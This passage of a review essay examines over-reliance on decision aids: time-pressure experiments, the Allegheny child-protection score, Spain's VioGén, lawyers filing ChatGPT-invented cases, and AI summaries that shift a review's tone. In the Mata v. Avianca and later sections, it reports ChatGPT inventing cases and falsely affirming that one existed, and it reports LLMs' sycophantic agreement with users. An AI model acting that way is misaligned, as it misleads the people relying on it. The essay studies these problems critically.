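Results differed in simulated airport screening. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, people performed worse under the shorter limit whether or not they had an aid. When the advice came afterwards, only people without an aid performed worse under the shorter limit.

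Rosbach and colleagues cite this study as an example of people relying less on automation when time is short. The performance results support a more modest conclusion, that any increase in reliance under the shorter limit was not enough to make up for the harm of hurrying. Participants mostly did worse than the aid alone, so following it more often could have helped them, yet the shorter limit never improved their results.

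In a related experiment, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had people uncover each X-ray with a mouse, which recorded how much of it they searched. People given five seconds instead of ten searched less of the bags that contained no target and were more likely to miss a target, even with an aid.

Part of the disagreement may come from when the deadline falls. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to consider the AI's suggestion. In spatial reasoning and counting tasks, people were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to consider it. The effect of having less time to study the problem depended on the task. People who have already answered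 may keep their first answer if they have only a moment to consider contrary advice. If they have barely seen the evidence, though, they have little to go on except the aid.

The time it takes to read advice also matters. An alien puzzle took about a minute without timers, while a recommendation was one line long, so accepting it could save a lot of time. In the puzzle study, consulting the chatbot used up part of the 30 seconds. A deadline should increase deference most when advice is quick to read and slow to check, and may reduce it when consulting the advice takes up much of the time. This would fit the results, but none of these experiments varied reading time alone.

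Explanations can also take time to read. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They made better decisions when the system showed more of the information behind its advice. But they did worse with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, and the extra information did not narrow that gap.

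Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited only the time people had to look at the evidence. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then had unlimited time to change their minds. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

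People changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. But their first answers also differed from the system's more often after two seconds, because about 63% were right, compared with 68% after ten. If first answers were about as accurate when the system was wrong as when it was right, people changed roughly 45% of the answers that differed from the system's after two seconds and 42% after ten. The shorter look therefore made people worse at matching faces but, at most, slightly more willing to defer to the system.

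They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors after the shorter look either, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, which is too few to rule out an increase.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If hurried people stay too close to an aid's answer, one remedy is to have them give their own answer first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to make people think before they used an AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, report that asking people for their own answer first reduced over-reliance.

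If people answer before seeing the AI's advice and then stop adjusting too early, they will end up close to their own answer rather than the AI's. They also find out when they disagree with the AI, which is a good reason to suspect an error. Someone who sees the advice first may never notice that they would have answered differently. Checking the advice also takes less effort after answering first, because the person has already done much of the work.

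In the alien experiment with the timers on, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed 44% of its poor recommendations, compared with 59% among those who saw the advice first. Those who answered first took 14 seconds longer per alien. At those speeds, a person who answered first would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes and earn 17 marks. A person who saw the advice first would treat about 29 and earn 22 marks, but would also make more mistakes. Those extra mistakes may be acceptable when patients are waiting and errors are easy to correct, but not when a wrong prescription could kill.

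Answering first can also make people ignore good advice, since their own answer becomes an anchor. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their first answers. In the face-matching experiment, where everyone answered first, people's final answers were right 78.9% of the time, but they would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had always accepted the system's answer.

An aid could make people answer before seeing its advice only when this is likely to help. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more and a less over-reliant half, then looked at those who had received a mix of arrangements under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the more over-reliant half scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well both ways and were faster with the advice first. People's tendency to over-rely stayed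 fairly stable during the session, so a system could in principle identify who needed to answer first. The researchers did not test such a system, and their comparison of the two halves was exploratory.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds for predictions the AI was unsure about and ten for the rest. Overall, they did about as well as people whose time was divided differently. When they could also see the AI's confidence, they were better at rejecting wrong predictions the AI was unsure about. But this approach would give people only ten seconds to check a wrong prediction made with high confidence.

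## Risk scores and case knowledge in child protection and domestic violence

In the experiments on time pressure, people had much the same evidence as their aids, but child-protection workers and police officers often have evidence that their aid lacks, because they have spoken to somebody who knows the family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women whose partner or former partner has been violent. The Pennsylvania workers often departed from the score, but the best-known figure for Spain suggests that officers there rarely departed from VioGén's rating.

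### What the Allegheny score predicts

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen it in", which means sending a social worker to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's two statistical models, which use county records about everyone linked to the call, including earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. One estimates the chance that the county will place the child outside the home, and the other the chance that somebody will report concerns about the child again. The tool turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest score for any child in the call.

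If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

The score therefore predicts official actions and future reports, not whether anyone is hurting a child now. A family that has had little contact with public agencies could get a low score even if the call is alarming. The worker has heard the caller's account and can also look through the county's records. The county intended the score mainly for calls too vague or incomplete to base a decision on.

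### When the tool displayed wrong scores

A fault in the tool showed false scores to people deciding about real children, which no researcher could ethically do deliberately. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if a family had no history of a particular kind. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed up to December 2017 and compared them with what workers did. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

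| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Lowest displayed scores | about 30% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All calls displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated calls about twice as often if the score was too low, so they were not simply following the display. Social workers who visited the families with scores that were too low agreed that many needed help. They opened a case for more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

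The workers could have got these results without noticing the fault. When a family's score was too low, its records were more worrying than the score indicated, and the worker could read those records or hear about the same problems from the caller. Anyone who gave that evidence some weight would have investigated more of these families.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had mistakenly labelled mandatory, only nine percentage points below the rate for all mandatory calls. Some of this may be over-reliance, but many of these families' correct scores were probably just below the threshold of 18, so investigating them may have been sensible.

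The comparison may also be flawed. Some recalculated scores differed because the records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the suspected abuser. An investigation can itself cause such changes, so a family's recalculated score could be higher because the worker had ordered an investigation. This would make workers seem better at spotting scores that were too low than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

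The tool did change which calls workers investigated. The share they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many calls as it has staff for. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. It was about as high where the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, and the display can hardly have caused the rise in those cases. The estimate for them is rough because large errors were uncommon, but the tool's arrival may also have made workers pay more attention to the records in general.

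The new choices seem to have been better. The share of investigations that led to a new case or involved a family with a case already open rose from 37% before the tool to 44% afterwards.

### What the workers said they were doing

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed Allegheny workers and observed them using the tool. How much workers relied on the score depended on what else they knew about the family, what they believed the model could and could not do, and how much pressure they felt from the organisation. Workers also saw a mismatch between the score and their task, because they had to judge whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted events over a longer period.

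GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a companion study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Kawakami and others, who analysed four years of screening decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9% with the workers' decisions, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. One worker explained that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with a family's situation today. A model that counts old criminal records will give higher scores to groups that the police have arrested more often, and a worker who discounts those records will partly undo this.

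A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, because workers could also narrow it by missing Black children who were in danger. An old conviction may help predict what happens to a child even if it is irrelevant to the present call. But the workers were at least making the kind of correction that justifies having a person in the process, for a reason they could state and a supervisor could question.

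### How VioGén rates a woman's risk

VioGén has been in use since July 2007. When a woman reports violence, or police otherwise learn of it, an officer fills in a standard questionnaire about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, and each level requires the police to take certain protective measures. These range from periodic contact to permanent surveillance, according to AIthropology Lab's essay on the system, *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026).

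The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The officer must complete the form, never the woman, and should try to check her account against witnesses, relatives, documents and other sources. Officers may raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but the rules do not give them the power to lower it. The formula does not learn from new cases, so VioGén is a much simpler aid than a chatbot or an image classifier.

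*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, reports that officers kept the system's automatic risk level in 95% of cases. It concludes that police were in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so the figure is more than a decade old and describes an earlier version of the system.

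The 95% agreement also doesn't show how much officers deferred to VioGén. They filled in the form themselves, so the result already partly reflected their own view of the case. An officer who thought a woman was in serious danger could answer "yes" to a borderline question and get a higher level without overriding the score. Where officers could only raise the level, the agreement also includes every case they thought VioGén had rated too high. Nobody has a set of VioGén cases with known wrong scores, like the one the Allegheny fault produced, so it is unclear how many of the 95% should have had a different level.

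### Women with a low rating

Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband beat her, and told them that he regularly punched and kicked her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home. Her husband later killed her.

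The Comunidad de Madrid (2026) found a similar pattern in March 2026, when it reported that VioGén had assigned a low risk to three of the last four women in the region allegedly killed by partners or former partners. It asked the national government to review the questionnaires. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the regional government repeated the request in October, after finding that only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating.

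Three out of four killings could involve women with a low rating even if the ratings were informative. Suppose 90 of every 100 women have a low rating, and each of the other ten is three times as likely to be killed. Women with a low rating would then account for 90 ÷ (90 + 30), or 75%, of the killings, because there are so many more of them. Better protection for women with higher ratings would raise that share further by preventing some of their deaths.

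Killings are also too rare for anyone to predict with much precision. AIthropology Lab reports that partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain in 2026 by 23 November, and that 13 of those women's cases had previously reached a court. VioGén had 106,972 active cases at the end of September. Even if all 13 women were among them, the rate would be about one killing per 8,000 cases. A test that flagged 80% of the women who were killed and 5% of the others would flag more than 500 women for each killing it correctly predicted.

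A killing after a low rating does not by itself prove that the officer or the formula made a mistake. But the women rated "low" are a large group who have already suffered violence, and a few of them are in mortal danger. In each case, the officer's main protection against error is to look for what is missing from the form.

Some 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with VioGén, and only 35% knew their risk level. Eticas worked from outside after the ministry did not take up its offer of a free internal audit, so the interviews may not represent all the women in the system. The audit also found that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received help, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

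### What changed in 2025

The government introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in late 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. StopVAW's *Spain* (2025) notes that the overhaul followed criticism that the old system had failed women who were later harmed. The new version adds indicators and recalibrates the formula, changes that the Government Delegation in Melilla (2025) expects will reduce errors.

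The protocol also removed the lowest of the five old levels, "not appreciated", which meant that the system had detected no particular risk. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledged that this label was hard to reconcile with the serious assaults that sometimes followed it. Women who would have received it are now rated at least "low". The change could also help officers, because "low risk" gives them less reason to stop looking than "no risk" does. But a new label does not improve the underlying prediction, and "low" now covers a wider range of cases.

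Officers must tell each woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it. That gives her a chance to point out anything they have missed. Few of the women Eticas interviewed could have done this.

### Why the two groups may have behaved differently

The source of the scores is a better explanation than the type of task for why call workers departed from theirs more often, since both aids make forecasts about people. The Allegheny score comes from county records, while the worker's impression comes largely from the call, so the worker learns something when the two disagree. The Spanish score summarises the answers an officer has just entered from a woman's account, so he has less reason to expect it to conflict with what he thinks. If she was too frightened to mention a weapon, his estimate of the danger and the formula's will both be too low.

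Training may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the call workers had learned to screen calls before there was a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. The researchers wonder whether people who start the job with the tool will do as well. Spanish police have had VioGén since 2007, so many officers who use it have probably never assessed a case without it.

Formal permission to override a risk score does not by itself explain how often workers do so. Allegheny's workers dismissed a mandatory label about a third of the time, even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Spanish officers seldom raised a risk level, although they could do it on their own judgement.

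The time available for each case probably matters, because checking is harder when time is short. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the good results in Allegheny partly to workers having time to inspect the records. In Spain, officers must complete an assessment before the woman leaves the police station, so that her protection can start at once. They have up to 72 hours to revise it, which gives them time to speak to a neighbour or relative, but by then they have already seen a risk level that could anchor their judgement. Experiments on automation bias rarely include time pressure or similar constraints. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a child welfare agency, argues that such pressures largely determine how officials use an algorithm.

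Staff shortages also limit what an override can achieve. If a county can investigate only 45% of calls, a worker who adds one family has to leave out another. A Spanish officer who raises a woman's risk level commits colleagues to protecting her, and must alert superiors if the unit cannot provide all the measures.

### Who is blamed for an override

An official who wrongly overrides a decision aid can face very different consequences from one who wrongly follows it, even when the harm is the same. Overriding the aid is a visible personal decision, while an official who followed it can say that he applied the procedure.

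Suppose a call worker puts the chance of serious harm at 2% for a family with a mandatory label. An investigation would distress the family and take a social worker away from a child in more danger. But if she dismisses the label, there is a 2% chance that she will have to explain why she overruled a warning about a child who was then hurt. If she investigates, nobody is likely to ask why. She may choose the investigation to protect herself, even though she believes it is the wrong use of the county's time.

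A low score creates the opposite incentive. If she has doubts about a family with a score of three and does nothing, she can use the score as an excuse. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to follow the aid's output, high or low, without believing it. Some radiologists in the aneurysm study felt the same pressure and said they would follow up any mark for legal reasons.

In Spain, officers cannot lower a woman's risk level, so none can be blamed for downgrading a woman who is later killed. Raising the level carries no such danger, which ought to encourage overrides. If officers still rarely raise levels, the more likely reasons are that doing so creates extra work for colleagues and that a low level protects officers from blame when they do nothing. A supervisor's approval, as in Allegheny, may encourage overrides by sharing responsibility for them, although it also takes effort to obtain.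 These are plausible explanations rather than findings. Kawakami and colleagues documented organisational pressure, but neither they nor De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much of workers' agreement with the score came from fear of blame.

### Can a score displace a person's testimony?

Critics of risk scores worry that the number can replace the evidence a woman gives when she tells the police that her husband beats her. A yes-or-no form can record that he has made threats, but not that he made one last night in a tone she had never heard before. VioGén produces a report with the risk level and the answers, which goes to the judge and prosecutor, who were not in the room when she spoke. AIthropology Lab argues that women do most of the work of making violence visible, while other people decide what happens next.

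The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) describes the risk assessment as a probability that helps officers decide, never as confirmation of the facts reported. An officer can therefore believe everything a woman reports even when her risk level is low. The danger is that a busy officer treats the score as a judgement on whether her account is true, much as police have ignored alibis after a facial recognition match.

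The main reply is that people often judge testimony badly. Two officers can hear the same account and reach different conclusions, and either may be less inclined to believe a woman if she is drunk or angry, or speaks poor Spanish. A form at least makes them ask every woman the same questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did.

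Letting officials override a score does not guarantee fairness, because overrides can be biased too. In Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions, which De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The judges' discretion widened the racial gap, whereas workers' discretion in Allegheny narrowed it.

There is also evidence that scores can protect children. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when workers had an algorithm's support. Racial gaps also narrowed among low-risk children. The experiment compared workers with and without the tool, so it supports giving workers a score to consider, not letting the score decide.

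Testimony is most useful when it contains something the model could not have used. If a caller says that a father with no record has just threatened his children with a knife, a low score based on old records is almost irrelevant. A worker's vague sense that a mother seems nice is much weaker evidence, and may reflect the mother's class or race. Requiring officials to name the fact behind an override would make it harder to pass off prejudice as case knowledge, but it would also exclude some good hunches that people cannot put into words.

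### Both systems in 2026

The evidence on Allegheny is mostly about the tool's early years. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data end in 2017, and the interviews were published in 2022. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an undated page by a consultancy, still presents the county as a model of public accountability but gives little information about how its workers use the score today. Staff who joined after August 2016 will not have worked without a score, an experience that may have protected their predecessors. Research continues elsewhere, but *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann et al., 2026) notes that how officials combine scores with their own expertise has proved difficult to study.

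Spain is preparing to revise VioGén again. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced new indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry has studied dozens of killings and attempted killings to prepare a new police protocol, which the next government will have to introduce.

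More indicators would let the formula use some of what only the officer now knows, but they cannot help women whose situation never reaches the police. For 34 of the 47 women killed by 23 November, there was no earlier complaint on record and no medical report of injuries had reached a court.

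## Court filings and AI summaries used without checking the sources

Unlike a child-protection worker, who cannot look up whether a risk score is right, a lawyer who gets a court case from a chatbot can check it in minutes. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases that don't exist. People who read an AI summary can usually check it against the original, but doing so takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

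### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed a two-year deadline set by an aviation treaty. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Schwartz came to cite at least six cases that did not exist. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but in state courts, and this was a question of federal law. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, then asked for cases that supported the argument, and then for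 more cases.

Schwartz searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. His testimony suggests that he searched before he first cited the case, though he may have meant a later search. The failed search should have made him much more suspicious, but he told the judge he had assumed that the decision was unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said.

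A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the document because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style but did not read any of the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. As with the two-person crews in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, having a second person did not provide a second independent check.

In March Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. In April Judge Castel ordered copies, and the plaintiff's lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The *Varghese* excerpt refers to a claim over one man's death and then switches to a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Castel called the excerpt's legal analysis "gibberish".

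Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the main legal databases. In May he presented this exchange as if the answer had misled him, but in June he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel found the accounts contradictory and treated them as evidence of bad faith. If the June account is true, ChatGPT's answer cannot have caused the filing, because the court already had the invented cases when he asked.

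Asking the chatbot was a poor check whenever he did it. A system that had made up a case could easily give a false assurance that it was real, so the chance of catching the error (d in the rule for when a check is worth making) was low. Searching a complete legal database for the citation would almost certainly have exposed the error.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to the case's entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, and that things would have looked very different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. Automation bias may explain why the lawyers submitted the fake cases. Fear of the consequences more likely explains why they stood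 by the cases after both Avianca and the judge had failed to find them.

### More than 2,000 cases

*Mata* was the first case of this kind to get wide publicity. Willison (2025), who writes about AI, recalls hoping that the story would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 206 cases worldwide by July 2025 (NPR, 2025). His database listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. It grew by an average of five entries a day between May and October, although some may be older decisions that he found late.

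The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It includes people who represented themselves, so it is not a count of lawyers. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, and Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". It also can't show how often court documents prepared with AI cite fake cases, because nobody knows how many such documents there are. The count could rise because more people use AI, because judges and opponents check more citations, or because lawyers have become more careless.

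Judges have become less willing to accept ignorance as a defence. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course in using AI for legal work. The judge wrote that not knowing the risks of AI was "no longer an excuse", though he still granted part of the motion. In another ruling, in January 2026, Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned, as Castel had in 2023, that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and can damage the reputation of judges named as their authors.

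### Why lawyers still skip the check

Lack of time does not explain *Mata* well. Schwartz asked for more time, citing a planned holiday and the length of Avianca's papers, and the judge gave him an extra month. The lawyers filed the document nearly seven weeks after Avianca's motion. Lawyers' explanations to a judge who may punish them are also weak evidence of why they acted, because they have good reason to blame a deadline or a piece of software.

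*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses *Mata* as an example of skilled professionals relying on plausible-sounding output. They think this is especially likely when people lack the time or resources to evaluate it. In *Mata*, lack of resources fits better than lack of time, since the firm did not subscribe to either of the main legal databases. But Schwartz admitted he knew of free websites where he could have entered a citation and read the decision.

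The cost of checking may also seem high compared with the likely penalty. If a document cites ten cases and each takes three minutes to look up, the check costs $150 for a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour. If a $1,000 fine were the only risk, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fine was above 15%. With a $5,000 fine, the threshold would be 3%. A lawyer who has used a chatbot many times without trouble may think the chance is far below either threshold.

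A fine is only part of the loss. The client may lose a good argument, and Charlotin told AFP that the lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", even though some of these lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Much of the harm falls on the client, the opponent and the court rather than the lawyer.

Experience can also mislead lawyers into thinking they don't need to check citations. A lawyer who files unchecked citations faces no consequences if they happen to be real, or if one is fake and the other side doesn't check either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad chatbot when somebody told them the right answers, but a lawyer may get no such feedback until a judge orders copies of the cases.

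Answers from specialised legal software still need checking. Some legal research tools retrieve documents from a database and then use an LLM to write an answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

Looking up a citation quickly exposes an invented case, but a lawyer also has to read a real decision to find out whether it supports the argument. That might take half an hour instead of three minutes, so the expected saving would have to be ten times as large to justify it. For *Mata*, Charlotin counts seven instances of misrepresented case law, alongside ten of invented case law. The fake *Varghese* opinion itself cited some real decisions for points that do not appear in them.

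### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because the writer chooses what to leave out. Researchers at the University of California San Diego give an example in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an early version of their paper on AI summaries. In a long review of a Samsung tablet, a customer called it fun and useful for the price, and praised its apps, speed, weight and looks. She also complained about the storage, connection, speakers and battery, and ended by saying she was returning it.

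GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, reduced this to four sentences. They mention the customisation options, the apps, the storage, connection and battery problems, and the return, all of which were in the review. But they leave out the price, the speed, the looks and the customer's remark that she still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. The researchers' software classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative.

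Each statement in the summary checks out on its own, so a reader could catch this only by comparing the summary with the whole review. Checking for a fake citation takes a small fraction of the time it took to write the argument, but fully checking a summary takes as long as reading the original. Anyone who always checks fully gains nothing from the summary. It makes more sense to read the original when the decision is important and accept some distortion otherwise.

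In the final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes affect what people buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

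The university describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. More importantly, the figure applies only to AI summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Alessa and colleagues explain in their reply to the paper's reviewers that the experiment used no others. People would naturally be more willing to buy after reading praise than after reading criticism. The experiment recorded what people said they would buy, not what they bought. They also said they would pay 4.5% more for a product after reading the summary.

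Summaries like these seem to be uncommon. In the early version of the paper, each of the four models turned a neutral or negative review positive about 4% of the time. If purchases rose by 32 points in those cases and stayed the same in all others, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. Even that may be too high, because some summaries were less favourable than the reviews. GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of reviews more favourable and 8.1% less favourable, so it might have had almost no effect on total sales, though it could still lead individual customers to buy the wrong product.

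Across all the models in the final paper, 26.4% of summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the tone of the original. Some of these changes may be measurement errors. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each text as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, the original, its summary or both would be mislabelled in about 15% of pairs. Three of the four models in the early version appeared to change the tone of a review about that often. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because a model that mislabels a review will often mislabel its summary in the same way.

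One of the paper's reviewers objected that a change of emphasis may be reasonable editing, and that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarisers. The tablet review supports the first objection, because its author sent the tablet back, so a negative summary arguably conveys her verdict better than a neutral one would. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary should keep the original writer's judgement, and that companies use AI summaries on too large a scale for human ones to be a realistic alternative.

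Newer models are not necessarily more faithful than GPT-3.5 and the other older models in the early version. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two more recent models added later, changed the tone of 46% and 42% of news interviews, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four.

The people in the purchase experiment saw only the summary, so they could not have noticed that it differed from the review. By the stricter definition, they were not over-relying on it. The experiment did not test how many shoppers would check the reviews if they could scroll down to them.

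### Answers that appear unasked

Search engines and writing software increasingly show AI answers that nobody requested. In the last of their five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues tested what happens when people cannot avoid seeing the answer. They reused the six film questions and the advice, which was nearly always wrong. Some participants again stood to gain or lose ten cents, and anyone could decline to answer without penalty.

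| Share of questions | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The last column is what remains after the other two. When there was no money at stake, people who saw the AI's answer almost never said "I don't know". The share of right answers also fell from 27% to 7%, so many people must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

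Money made people more careful, but not nearly careful enough. On these figures, the average participant with money at stake would have lost about four cents over the six questions without AI and 39 cents with it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

Across the three experiments that scored right answers, when no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. As in the puzzle study, access to AI also raised people's confidence.

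Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers how much people feel they need to know before they respond. They acknowledge that people may instead have trusted the AI, and that their experiments cannot separate the two explanations. They also did not test an AI that was usually right, in which case fewer people saying "I don't know" would be an improvement.

The researchers think the risk may be greater with an LLM than with an ordinary search, because a search can bring up sources that disagree, while an LLM gives a single answer. That seems plausible, but none of the experiments included an ordinary search. They also did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, so it is unclear whether those who rejected the AI's answer had checked it or only doubted it.

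### What makes the text convincing

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake polished writing for reliable content. LLMs write fluently and can copy experts' habits, such as citing sources, structuring answers clearly and sounding confident. They write the same way when the content is invented, so readers can't tell from the style which answers are wrong. Their conversational manner, including follow-up questions and expressions of sympathy, can also make them seem more competent and trustworthy.

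Schwartz's description of the fake cases fits this account. He told the court that they had "various indicia of reliability", including case names, judges from the right courts and detailed legal analysis that sounded authentic. Such details take a court a lot of work to produce, and would take a person some effort to forge. An LLM can generate them in seconds, so they are no longer good evidence that a case exists. The flaws were in the reasoning, and a lawyer would notice them only by reading closely.

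The list also includes a lack of expressed uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that signs of uncertainty affect how much people rely on an AI, but they point out that LLMs cannot yet reliably estimate their own uncertainty. If a model hedged its right answers as often as its wrong ones, the warnings would only make people trust all its answers a little less.

LLMs also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues think this can reinforce what people already believe and discourage them from questioning it. Schwartz asked for an argument that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and then for cases to support it, without first asking whether it does. If there were no such cases, a search of a legal database would have returned nothing, and he would have had a sign that his argument might be weak.

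Ibrahim and colleagues base all this on earlier studies, including some of their own, not on a new experiment on these features. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had AI answers with people who had none, so their results cannot show whether fluency, tone or simply having an answer made the difference. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in different styles, such as with and without expressing doubt, or in polished and clumsy prose. The trial in which doctors saw a traffic light next to ChatGPT's advice came close to testing the effect of doubt. The doctors did better with the warnings, but these came from a separate display, and the wording of the advice stayed the same.

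### What people do when they rely too much

Most experiments on over-reliance record only people's final answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also recorded how people worked. They gave 77 people recruited at two universities a chatbot based on GPT-4 and logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

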